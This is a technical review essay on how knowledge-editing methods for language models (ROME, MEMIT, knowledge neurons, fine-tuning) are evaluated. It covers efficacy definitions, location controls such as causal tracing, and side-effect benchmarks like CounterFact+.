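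Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, ran several of the same methods as Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL. They got 30.5% for knowledge neurons and 99.9% for ROME, both close to the earlier figures, and 93.8% for MEND, compared with 99.1% earlier. Agreement between the two groups makes a simple mistake less likely, but both could have used unsuitable settings.

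Fine-tuning is the clearest case of a baseline that researchers set up badly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* traces most of the trouble to the order of training. Editing studies typically trained the model on each fact until it was learned and never returned to it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes repeated passes over the whole set. The paper compared the two methods by editing 1,000 zsRE facts, split into five groups of 200, into LLaMA-3 8B. After all the edits, the model trained on one fact at a time got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. The model trained with repeated passes got between 97% and 99% of every group right.

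For FT-M, a common version of fine-tuning, changing only this procedure raised efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7%. For AdaLoRA, which trains a compact set of extra weights, efficacy rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Another version of fine-tuning, FT-L, stayed at zero either way. The paper attributes this to FT-L training only on the last token of the answer. The choice of version also matters in other tests. When Huang and colleagues edited Llama2-7B on zsRE, FT-L scored 53.8% and FT-M 99.98%, so a researcher could make fine-tuning look poor or nearly perfect by choosing which version to test.

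One objection is that repeated passes require all the facts at once, whereas some editors are meant for facts that arrive one by one. The authors reply that real updates rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that retraining on the accumulated set takes little compute. This is a good answer for someone keeping a chatbot up to date, but a comparison of methods should also give the facts in a batch to any other editor that can use one, such as MEMIT.

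*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a different task, editing in free text instead of triples. Carefully configured fine-tuning beat the specialised methods on all but one of the reported scores, and the authors suggest that its earlier failures may have come from poor settings. Some of the published advantage of specialised editors was therefore probably due to differences in how carefully each method was tuned.

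### Targets the model already favours

Christiano objected in 2021 that correcting a wrong answer may take only a small change if the model already ranks the right answer second. The problem is worse with some datasets, because the model gives the right answer before the edit.

In the zsRE ("zero-shot relation extraction") dataset, each record has a question, a rewording of it and an unrelated question, and the answers are true. For example, one record asks what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and the target is the correct year, 1958. If the model already knows this, the edit counts as a success even though the fact didn't need changing. In tests by Meng and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on zsRE.

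More capable models start higher. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama2-7B on three common datasets before and after editing:

| Dataset | Before editing | After FT-L | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 37.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| WikiData recent | 47.4% | 56.3% | 97.4% |
| WikiBio | 61.4% | 66.7% | 95.9% |

FT-L scores 66.7% on WikiBio, but the unedited model already scored 61.4%. FT-L therefore gained 5.3 points out of a possible 38.6, or about 14%, so its score does not mean that it succeeds on two facts in three.

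Huang and colleagues then built a test on which the model scores zero before editing. They turned facts from Wikidata, a large public database, into questions, left out those with more than one right answer, and kept only those the model got wrong. FT-M had scored close to 100% on all three older datasets, but it scored only around 60% on the new test with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount.

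Huang and colleagues conclude that the older scores are a poor guide to how well editing corrects real errors. That seems right, but questions the model already answered correctly before editing can't explain the difference in this case. If FT-M scored 99.98% on zsRE after editing, it must have corrected nearly every question the model had previously got wrong. Something else must have made the new test harder, such as the facts themselves or how answers were marked. For the older datasets, Huang and colleagues used the evaluation setting of an earlier benchmark, which probably gave credit token by token, while their own test compares the model's written answers with the correct ones.

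CounterFact avoids the head start differently, by using false targets. Each of its 21,919 records takes a true fact and replaces its object with one from another fact with the same relation. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. This claim is unlikely to appear in the model's training data, so if the model answers "Glasgow" after the edit, the edit is very probably the reason.

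Unedited models already score above zero. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false target a higher probability than the true object in 22.2% of CounterFact records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. In GPT-2 XL the true object was ahead by only 4.8 percentage points on average, so in many records the model can't have strongly favored the true object. An edit to one of these records may add a new answer without replacing an old one. Hase and colleagues dealt with this by taking a tenth of CounterFact and keeping only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, which left 652 facts, or about three in ten of those sampled.

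Edits with false targets test whether a method can override something the model learned, which is what matters for claims about where facts are stored. Most users want to correct the model's mistakes, and edits to known errors test whether a method can do that. A high success rate on one kind of edit doesn't guarantee a high rate on the other.

CounterFact and zsRE were the two datasets on which Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022. These were their efficacy results for GPT-2 XL:

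| Method | zsRE: target on top | CounterFact: target more probable than true object | CounterFact: average lead of target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 22.2% | −4.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3% | 99.1% | 91.5 |
| MEND | 75.9% | 99.1% | 70.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | not tested | 28.7% | −3.4 |
| ROME | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.9 |

By 2022, efficacy on these datasets was already too close to 100% to separate the better methods. ROME did very well on it, but so did plain fine-tuning. ROME's advantage was on the other measures. It scored 96.4% on reworded CounterFact prompts, compared with 87.9% for plain fine-tuning and 48.7% for constrained fine-tuning, and it did much less damage than plain fine-tuning to answers about similar subjects.

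### Three definitions of success

The columns of that table use different criteria, and papers that report "efficacy" may mean any of the following.

Under the criterion that comes with CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the target is more probable than the old answer. Recent papers such as *HiEdit* (2026) still use this criterion.

One criterion, used in the zsRE tests, counts an edit as successful only if the target is the model's top prediction. When the target has several tokens, the usual method checks each token with the correct earlier ones already filled in and gives partial credit, so three correct tokens out of four earn 0.75. A stricter version gives credit only if every token is correct.

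Under exact match, an edit succeeds if the model writes an answer identical to the expected one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) combines exact match with a softer score called F1, which is based on the words the two answers share. If the model writes "the city of Cork" and the expected answer is "Cork", the exact match score is zero. Precision is 1/4 because one of the model's four words is correct, and recall is 1 because the expected word is present. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.4. Other datasets accept any text that contains the target.

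All of these look only at the model after the edit, so they can't separate a large change from a small one. Hase and colleagues use a score that can:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the target. The score is the rise in that probability divided by the largest possible rise, 1 − p_before. It is 0 if the probability did not change, 1 if the target became certain, and negative if the target became less probable. The division makes facts with different starting probabilities comparable.

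The definitions can give different results for the same edit, as two hypothetical examples show. Both edits are meant to change a model's answer for the capital of Ireland from Dublin to Cork. Edit A is the earlier example, in which "a" ends up ranked first. Edit B starts from a model that already gave the two cities similar probabilities.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Cork" | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
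| Probability of "Dublin" | 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.37 |
| Top prediction after the edit | "a" (0.35) | "Cork" (0.45) |
| More probable than the old answer? | Yes | Yes |
| On top? | No | Yes |
| Exact match? | No | Yes, if the answer ends there |
| Rewrite score | 0.29 / 0.99 ≈ 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.08 |

Edit A changed the model a great deal but fails two of the three definitions, while edit B barely changed it and can pass all three. Someone who wants a usable model would prefer B's result, but A is better evidence that the edit did something. The rewrite score cannot replace the other criteria, because a score of 0.29 does not show whether the target became the most probable output. A score above 0.5 does show this, at least for one-token targets, because the target's probability must then be more than one half and no other token can be more probable.

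The average gap in probability between the target and the true object also distinguishes methods with similar success rates. In experiments by Wei and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, MEND and MEMIT both made the target more probable than the true object in about 94% of CounterFact cases, but the target's average lead was 45 percentage points with MEND and 64 with MEMIT.

Kwon and colleagues report results under two of the definitions for the same 2,000 CounterFact edits, which they made with MEMIT to OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. The target was more probable than the old answer in 96.1% of cases, and the target's tokens were the model's top prediction 83.0% of the time. On reworded prompts, the figures were 83.1% and 44.3%. One could truthfully write that the edits carried over to about five in six reworded prompts, or that the edited model got fewer than half of the tokens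 right on those prompts.

### When the definition decides which method wins

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tested whether a stricter criterion lowers every method's score by the same amount, in which case the choice of criterion would matter little for comparing methods. They took 2,048 random examples from each of four datasets, made the edits in batches of 16, and scored the same edited models in several ways.

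Two of their four editors change the model itself: MEMIT, which calculates the new weights directly, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The other two put the new facts into the prompt. The in-context editor inserts all of them, and the retriever looks up the four that seem most relevant to the question. These were the results for GPT-J on CounterFact:

| Editor | More probable than old answer | On top | Target appears in written answer |
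|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Retriever | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| In-context | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| No edit | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |

MEMIT scores clearly highest on the criterion its developers used for CounterFact. It comes last when the target has to be the model's top prediction, and third when the target has to appear in the written answer. Pohl and colleagues describe it as the worst on both of these other criteria, but LoRA scores slightly lower on written answers in their own figures. The pattern was the same for GPT-2 XL, although MEMIT's lead there was only 1.3 points, which could be chance.

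These scores measure more than efficacy. The unedited model gets 61.4% in the first column, presumably because the scores pool all of a dataset's prompts, including those whose answers should stay the same. The reversal therefore concerns overall performance on CounterFact and may not hold for the edited prompts alone. The tuning was also uneven, since Pohl and colleagues adjusted LoRA for batches of 16 but ran MEMIT with its published settings. Neither point undermines the main finding, because the edited models within each row are the same and only the scoring differs.

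On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that depend on edited facts, the choice of criterion even affects whether MEMIT seems to do anything. When the target had to rank first, GPT-J scored 21.1% with MEMIT's edits and 20.4% without them. When the target had to appear in the written answer, it scored 15.3% with the edits and 5.0% without them.

Pohl and colleagues think checking written answers is perhaps the most valid method, since people use language models to write text. But a target can appear in a text by accident. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", where the target was Rome, one edited model wrote about his time in the Italian parliament, then added that he was born in Rome. The automatic check counted this as a success. The researchers judged 200 sets of answers by hand, most picked because a match had appeared late in the text. For 24-token answers, the automatic check agreed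 with the human verdict in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset. False matches became more common once answers ran past about 30 tokens, so where a researcher cuts off the answer also affects the success rate.

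## Would editing another place have worked as well? Controls on location

A success rate measures only how often an edit works, but researchers often also treat success as evidence of where a fact is stored. They search for the neurons or layers that hold the fact, change the weights there, and take a changed answer as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues cite ten earlier studies that checked a location this way, including the one by Dai and colleagues.

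The same edit might have worked elsewhere in the model. A location control tests this by making the edit in another place and comparing the results. Some controls are much stronger than others, and the arithmetic of the knowledge-neuron edit helps explain why.

### Why an active neuron is enough

Dai and colleagues' edit to neuron i shifts the layer's output by aᵢ(λ₂**t′** − λ₁**t**), where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and **t** and **t′** are the embeddings of the old answer and the target answer.

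Suppose that this shift reaches the end of the model unaltered. BERT scores a word by the inner product of its embedding with the final vector. If both embeddings have length 1 and their inner product is c, the target's score rises by aᵢ(λ₂ − λ₁c) and the old answer's score changes by aᵢ(λ₂c − λ₁). The target therefore gains on the old answer by the difference:

aᵢ(λ₁ + λ₂)(1 − c)

This is positive for any neuron with a positive activation, as Christiano had argued. The expression does not include the neuron's old value vector, which is where the neuron's share of the fact would have to be.

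For a numerical example, take λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8, as in the conference version of the paper, and let c be 0.4. Each unit of activation then raises the score of "Cork" by 7.6 and that of "Dublin" by 2.2, a gain of 5.4 for "Cork". Before the edit the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.70 and "Cork" 0.01. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so "Cork" has to make up ln 70, or about 4.25. Here is what happens after an edit to one of three imaginary neurons:

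| What the neuron responds to | Activation | Gain for "Cork" | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about Irish cities | 1.0 | 5.4 | "Cork" is 3.2 times as probable as "Dublin" |
| Any sentence that is about to name a place | 1.0 | 5.4 | "Cork" is 3.2 times as probable as "Dublin" |
| Text about television shows | 0.01 | 0.05 | "Dublin" is 66 times as probable as "Cork" |

The place-name neuron gives exactly the same result as the Irish neuron, so comparing the Irish neuron only with the television neuron is not enough to show that the Irish neuron stores the fact.

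In a real model, later layers process the shift and may distort it, so the calculation fits best near the top of the network. Randomly drawn neurons are therefore an even weaker control, because they come from all twelve layers, while Dai and colleagues found their knowledge neurons mostly in the top ones. Their attribution score also includes the activation as a factor, so the search can never select a neuron with zero activation. The gap they found between knowledge neurons and random ones is roughly what we would expect if only activation and depth mattered.

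A better control would use neurons in the same layers that are equally active on the same prompt. The neurons that Dai and colleagues chose by activity come close, but they were about five times as active as the knowledge neurons on relevant text. If that carries over to the test prompts, editing them would push the model towards the target answer about five times as hard. But they were nearly as active on random text as on relevant text, so the edited model might start answering "Cork" to many unrelated questions. In that case the choice of neurons would matter for side effects rather than efficacy, and a researcher would have to measure both to notice.

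### How causal tracing works

ROME changes a whole layer's matrix, so its makers needed a way to choose a layer. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states. In an example from Hase and colleagues, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
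3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the state saved from the clean run, and let the later layers compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the rise in probability between the second run and the third. Hase and colleagues divide it by the largest possible rise, so that 1 means full recovery. If restoring a state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.40, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43.

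Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, which gives larger effects but locates them less precisely. With a window of ten layers, the result for "layer 5" comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the result for "layer 1" comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which favours layer 5. When Hase and colleagues made the window smaller, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

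Tracing finds vectors that carry information about the answer on one prompt. An MLP layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a large effect at a layer does not prove that the layer's weights hold the fact.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates what researchers miss when they change one place at a time. Suppose the output depends on two places through a cubic polynomial in x and y, where x and y measure how far each place has moved from its original state. The polynomial has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) contain both variables. Those three stay at zero as long as either place keeps its original state, so no single-place test can detect them. With five places, the share of terms that single-place tests miss rises from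 30% to 71%. An account of the model could therefore fit every single-place measurement and still be wrong about what happens when two attention heads change together.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing on average over many facts. The tracing effects were largest in the early and middle layers, and editing there worked well. But averages can agree even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared them one fact at a time, for 652 facts that GPT-J got right.

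For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked far from the usual editing layers, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME's edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero for most other layers. If an edit has to act where the model stores the fact, the layer 6 edits should have worked best on the facts with large tracing effects at layer 6.

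Hase and colleagues then tested how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score, their measure of edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. Near-perfect scores at those other layers also left little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, which makes them a fairer test. For those scores, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

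Most facts may also be spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of where they are stored. To address this objection, Hase and colleagues looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for those facts. The results were similar with another dataset, and with a search that sets states to zero instead of restoring them.

They also tried to make the two procedures more similar by changing what the edit had to do. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest contribution from tracing among four editing methods.

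| Task | What the edit should achieve | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The model answers "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | "Spain" becomes less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | "Spain" becomes more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Spain" even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

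Tracing helps most with fact forcing, which is set up almost exactly like tracing, with a noisy input and the goal of recovering the true answer. The gain was 3.2 points with fine-tuning of five layers and 0.3 with ROME. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the tracing results to choose one. The erasure result is more surprising, because removing a fact, more than any other task, seems to require knowing where it is.

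Their explanation is that each layer adds to a vector that passes through the whole network, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the other layers added. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. If that is right, tracing may well find where GPT-J stores "Seattle", but an edit doesn't have to be made there to work. Tracing may also point to the wrong place, and a correlation near zero is consistent with both possibilities.

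### Chosen and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch found that a location in Alpaca-7B passed a seemingly strict control but failed a better one. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether an answer was truthful. They then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

For their first edit, they took the difference between a head's average output on truthful answers and its average output on false ones, and added a multiple of that difference whenever the model wrote an answer. Another model scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and they multiplied the two scores so that evasive answers would not score highly. They then did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

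At that point, even with a random control, repeated draws and a tiny p-value, the random heads may have done worse because they got worse edits. The choice of heads and the edit relied on the same measurements. If a head's output barely differs between truthful and false answers, the classifier does badly and the head isn't selected. The estimated difference is also mostly noise, so an edit based on it is poor.

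Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The trained edit at the chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training across all the heads did. Trained edits at the same random sets as before often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as all the heads together. None of the five had an accurate classifier. At that rate, about 200 of the model's heads would each be this effective, although with a sample of 24 the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

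The chosen heads may still have something to do with truthfulness. They kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. A general tendency like truthfulness may also be easier to induce by editing anywhere in the model than a specific fact, such as a new capital for Ireland. But the experiment does show that a successful edit in one place isn't enough to conclude that the model encodes the edited property there, at least when nobody has tried equally good edits elsewhere. The random-neuron comparison for knowledge neurons has much the same flaw, since a fixed formula makes a strong edit at active neurons and a weak one at most others.

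### Using the same search on grammar

One can also test a search by giving it something that is not a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in "this", "that", "these" or "those", whereas Dai and colleagues had used answers like "Dublin".

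The search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. It identified the singular neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that", and the plural neuron every time for "these" and "those". It found neither neuron for words of the opposite number. Both neurons were in the top layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts.

By one measure, BERT's grammar is at least as localised as its facts. Niu and colleagues scored how similar attribution patterns were across prompts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Six sets of grammar prompts scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and six factual relations scored between 0.26 and 0.68.

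Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less probable and most singular words more probable. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and probably doesn't hold a rule of grammar, because "scattered" also became less probable. English allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" mostly appears with plural nouns. The edits also rarely changed whether BERT gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%.

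Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. A defender of knowledge neurons could answer that a model has to store grammar somewhere, and that the same kind of neuron could store both grammar and facts. I think that answer is sound but limited.

The grammar results still weaken the case that these neurons store facts, because they show that the search returns a few strong neurons for any prompt with a predictable answer. A neuron that makes the names of capitals more likely after the words "capital of" would score highly for "Dublin" without storing anything about Ireland.

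Causal tracing has a related problem. Meng and colleagues described two stages in factual recall, in which middle MLP layers retrieve the fact and later attention layers copy it to the end of the sentence. Niu and colleagues could not identify these two stages in their traces for grammar, or in many of their traces for facts.

### Neurons for a question, or neurons for a fact

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much the neurons selected for different wordings overlap before that filter. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons that the search selected for more than one wording by the number it selected for at least one. If the search selects A and B for the first wording, B and C for the second, and D for the third, only B recurs, so the score is 1/4.

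In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts had low scores under all three search methods, with averages of about 0.03. A different cutoff for "low" could change that share, but the remaining facts averaged less than 0.2, so the search mostly found different neurons for different wordings of those facts too. The share of low-scoring facts was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in LLaMA2-7B.

A noisy search could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested this by erasing the neurons they had found for one wording. On the low-scoring facts in LLaMA3-8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. If the search had returned arbitrary neurons, erasing them should not have affected the original wording so much more. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

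Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. If so, localisation can still succeed, but there is no single place where the model stores Ireland's capital. A claim about location would have to specify the wording of the question, and editing the neurons for one wording would change one route to the answer.

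### What localisation is still good for

Hase and colleagues still see some use in causal tracing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But tracing gave large effects for both attention and MLP layers, and only editing experiments showed that MLP layers were the better place to edit. So tracing can narrow the search, even if it can't pick the best layer for a particular fact.

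Researchers disagree about how far to generalise. Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding better how a model works may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues object that the failures so far come from looking only at MLP weights, and they expect a fuller account that includes attention to improve control. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is also optimistic, and argues that localisation can make unlearning and editing more robust.

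Robustness is a different standard from efficacy, because two edits may change an answer equally well at first but only one may survive further training. Testing whether location affects robustness requires knowing the right location, which an attribution method cannot supply. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that grading one method's locations against another's only measures whether the two methods agree.

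### Models with a known location

The way out is to put something into the model at a place of one's own choosing. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, did this with damage. They overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix, in layer 30 of a 27-billion-parameter model, with strong random noise. They then gave the undamaged model tools to inspect and repair the copy, without telling it where the fault was. It wrote a rule that caps extreme weights and applied the rule to the damaged matrix and 19 others. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 maths problems:

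| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 117 |
| Damaged | 0 |
| Damaged, with all 20 matrices capped | 66 |
| Damaged, with only the damaged matrix capped | 110 |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 capped | 1 |

When location matters, a location control should show that the same kind of change works at the right place and does almost nothing elsewhere.

The experiment shows that one can locate a source of damage, but damage is a poor model of a stored fact and is easier to locate. The noise was disrupting the network, so the repair only had to reduce it. The capped rows bore no resemblance to the originals, and the model did nearly as well as before without whatever those rows had held. The fault was also easy to spot, since the matrix's largest weight was 1,397 times its median, compared with at most 162 times in any other matrix. Nobody trained the best possible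 repair at the other places, which is the control that changed the result for Wang and Veitch.

Boglioni and colleagues come much closer with actual facts. They took fictional people from PANORAMA, a collection of synthetic profiles with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then used three existing methods to try to remove the details of half the groups, and checked which weights the methods had altered.

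Their measure is roughly the probability that a weight from the right set shows more sign of the edit than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller of their two models, SimNPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers, scored highest of the three methods, at 0.515. It suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a fourth method, which was given the location of the right weights in advance and scored 0.915. An edit can therefore look successful while mostly missing the weights where the researchers had put the information. Hase and colleagues could only infer this possibility from correlations.

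The location of the edit affected how long the removal lasted. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the edited models on other people's details, then asked them up to 200 times for each of 100 supposedly forgotten addresses. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest addresses. AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose what to change, leaked large portions of the set.

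That supports the argument from robustness, but not in every case. For phone numbers and licence numbers, SimNPO was as robust as the method with the known location, and in one setting MemFlex leaked nothing. The methods also differ in how they train, not only in location. A cleaner comparison would run the same training once on the right weights and once on an equally large random set. Weights scattered at random over the network are also an unnatural way to store information, and they are particularly hard for methods that look for whole layers or matrices. Boglioni and colleagues checked, though, whether AlphaEdit and MemFlex were more precise within the parts they could edit, and found no improvement.

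### Controls from weakest to strongest

1. Make the same edit at randomly chosen places. If the chosen place does no better, the claim about location has no support. Doing better is weak evidence, because most random places may be inactive on the prompt.

2. Use places in the same layers with the same activation on the prompt. For knowledge neurons, this removes the advantage that the formula gives to any active neuron. The comparison should include side effects, since that is where a well-chosen neuron may differ from one that is active on everything.

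3. Make the edit across the whole network and compare the results for each fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) moves a four-layer editing window through the network one layer at a time, but compares only the overall pattern with the localisation results, because the two experiments use different facts. The breadth of the comparison matters too. In a patching experiment in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a chosen site beat the best control at the same position in 17 of 39 cases, but beat the best control at any site or layer in only seven. The best of many controls owes something to luck, so researchers should pick it on one set of examples and run the comparison on another.

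4. Train the best edit separately at each place. This prevents a location from winning only because the editing method happens to suit it. It is expensive, and a sufficiently flexible edit may succeed almost anywhere, in which case edit success cannot identify a location at all.

5. Test the search on a model with facts in known weights. Only this control can show whether a search finds the right place, as opposed to a place where editing works. Artificial storage may differ from what ordinary training produces, so a search that passes still needs the other controls on facts that the model learned in the usual way.

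## Did anything else change? Tests for side effects

Even an edit that installs the right answer and acts at the right place can damage the rest of the model. Researchers therefore also test things the edit should have left alone, from those closest to the edited fact to those furthest from it. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they test facts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, then unrelated facts and ordinary text, and then general abilities, such as answering exam questions, which no single fact should affect.

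### Facts about similar subjects

To check for side effects on facts similar to the edited one, most papers use the neighbourhood score that Meng and colleagues introduced with CounterFact. Each record includes ten prompts about other subjects that share the edited fact's relation and true object. A prompt passes if the edited model still assigns the true object a higher probability than the edit's target, and the score is the share of prompts that pass.

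Suppose one test prompt for the Space Needle edit is "Pike Place Market is in the city of". The table gives made-up probabilities before the edit and after two kinds of damage. In one, the model also places the market in Paris, and in the other, it places the market in the nearby city of Tacoma.

| | Before the edit | Paris spreads | Tacoma takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
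| Paris | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Tacoma | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| All other words | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Passes the neighbourhood test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled score | | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Both damaged models pass, although Seattle has lost half its probability and, in the Tacoma case, no longer comes first.

Hase and colleagues use a scaled score that detects smaller shifts. They divide the change in the target's probability by the largest possible change, as in their rewrite score, and then subtract the result from 1. The probability of Paris rose by 0.24 and could have risen by 0.99, so the score is 1 − 0.24/0.99, or 0.76. In the Tacoma case the score is a perfect 1, because the probability of Paris hasn't changed.

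To catch both kinds of damage, a measure has to cover the whole vocabulary. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit, P*(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all words. The result is zero if nothing has changed. It is nearly the same for the two kinds of damage in the table.

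A neighbourhood score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% and the same model scored 75.4% after ROME edits, so the edits account for only 2.7 points of the 24.6-point shortfall from 100%. Knowledge-neuron edits lowered the score further, to 72.9%, even though they rarely installed the new answer.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

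Neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so these prompts should barely activate the new value. The test therefore misses side effects where they are most likely, in text that mentions the subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome. Once the word "Louvre" has appeared in the text, the edited model also completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

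Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model now reads a sentence stating this new "fact", followed by "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French". These were the scores for GPT-J:

| Editing method | Neighbourhood score | With the edited fact first |
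|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse when the prompt opens with a false statement, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words. So only the gap between the edited and unedited models counts as damage from the edit. With the false statement, that gap grows from 4 points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and from 4 to 9 for constrained fine-tuning, which does best of the three on this harder test.

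Some of that advantage probably comes from making a weaker edit. Edits made by constrained fine-tuning carry over to only about half of reworded prompts, so they are also less likely to affect unrelated ones. But the failure of ROME and MEMIT matters in practice, because people often mention one thing and then ask about another in the same conversation.

### Questions the model could not answer anyway

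Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on the unrelated questions in zsRE, and after edits with seven methods it scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Plain fine-tuning scored 23.2%, but on CounterFact it cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the zsRE score is insensitive to damage, because damage mostly affects subjects related to the edited one and randomly chosen questions are rarely about those subjects.

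Another reason is that the model may have answered these questions wrongly before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave 2,000 of them to an unedited Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters and had a second model judge the answers. Only 33% agreed with the answers in the dataset. On the other questions, a wrong answer after an edit is therefore no sign of damage.

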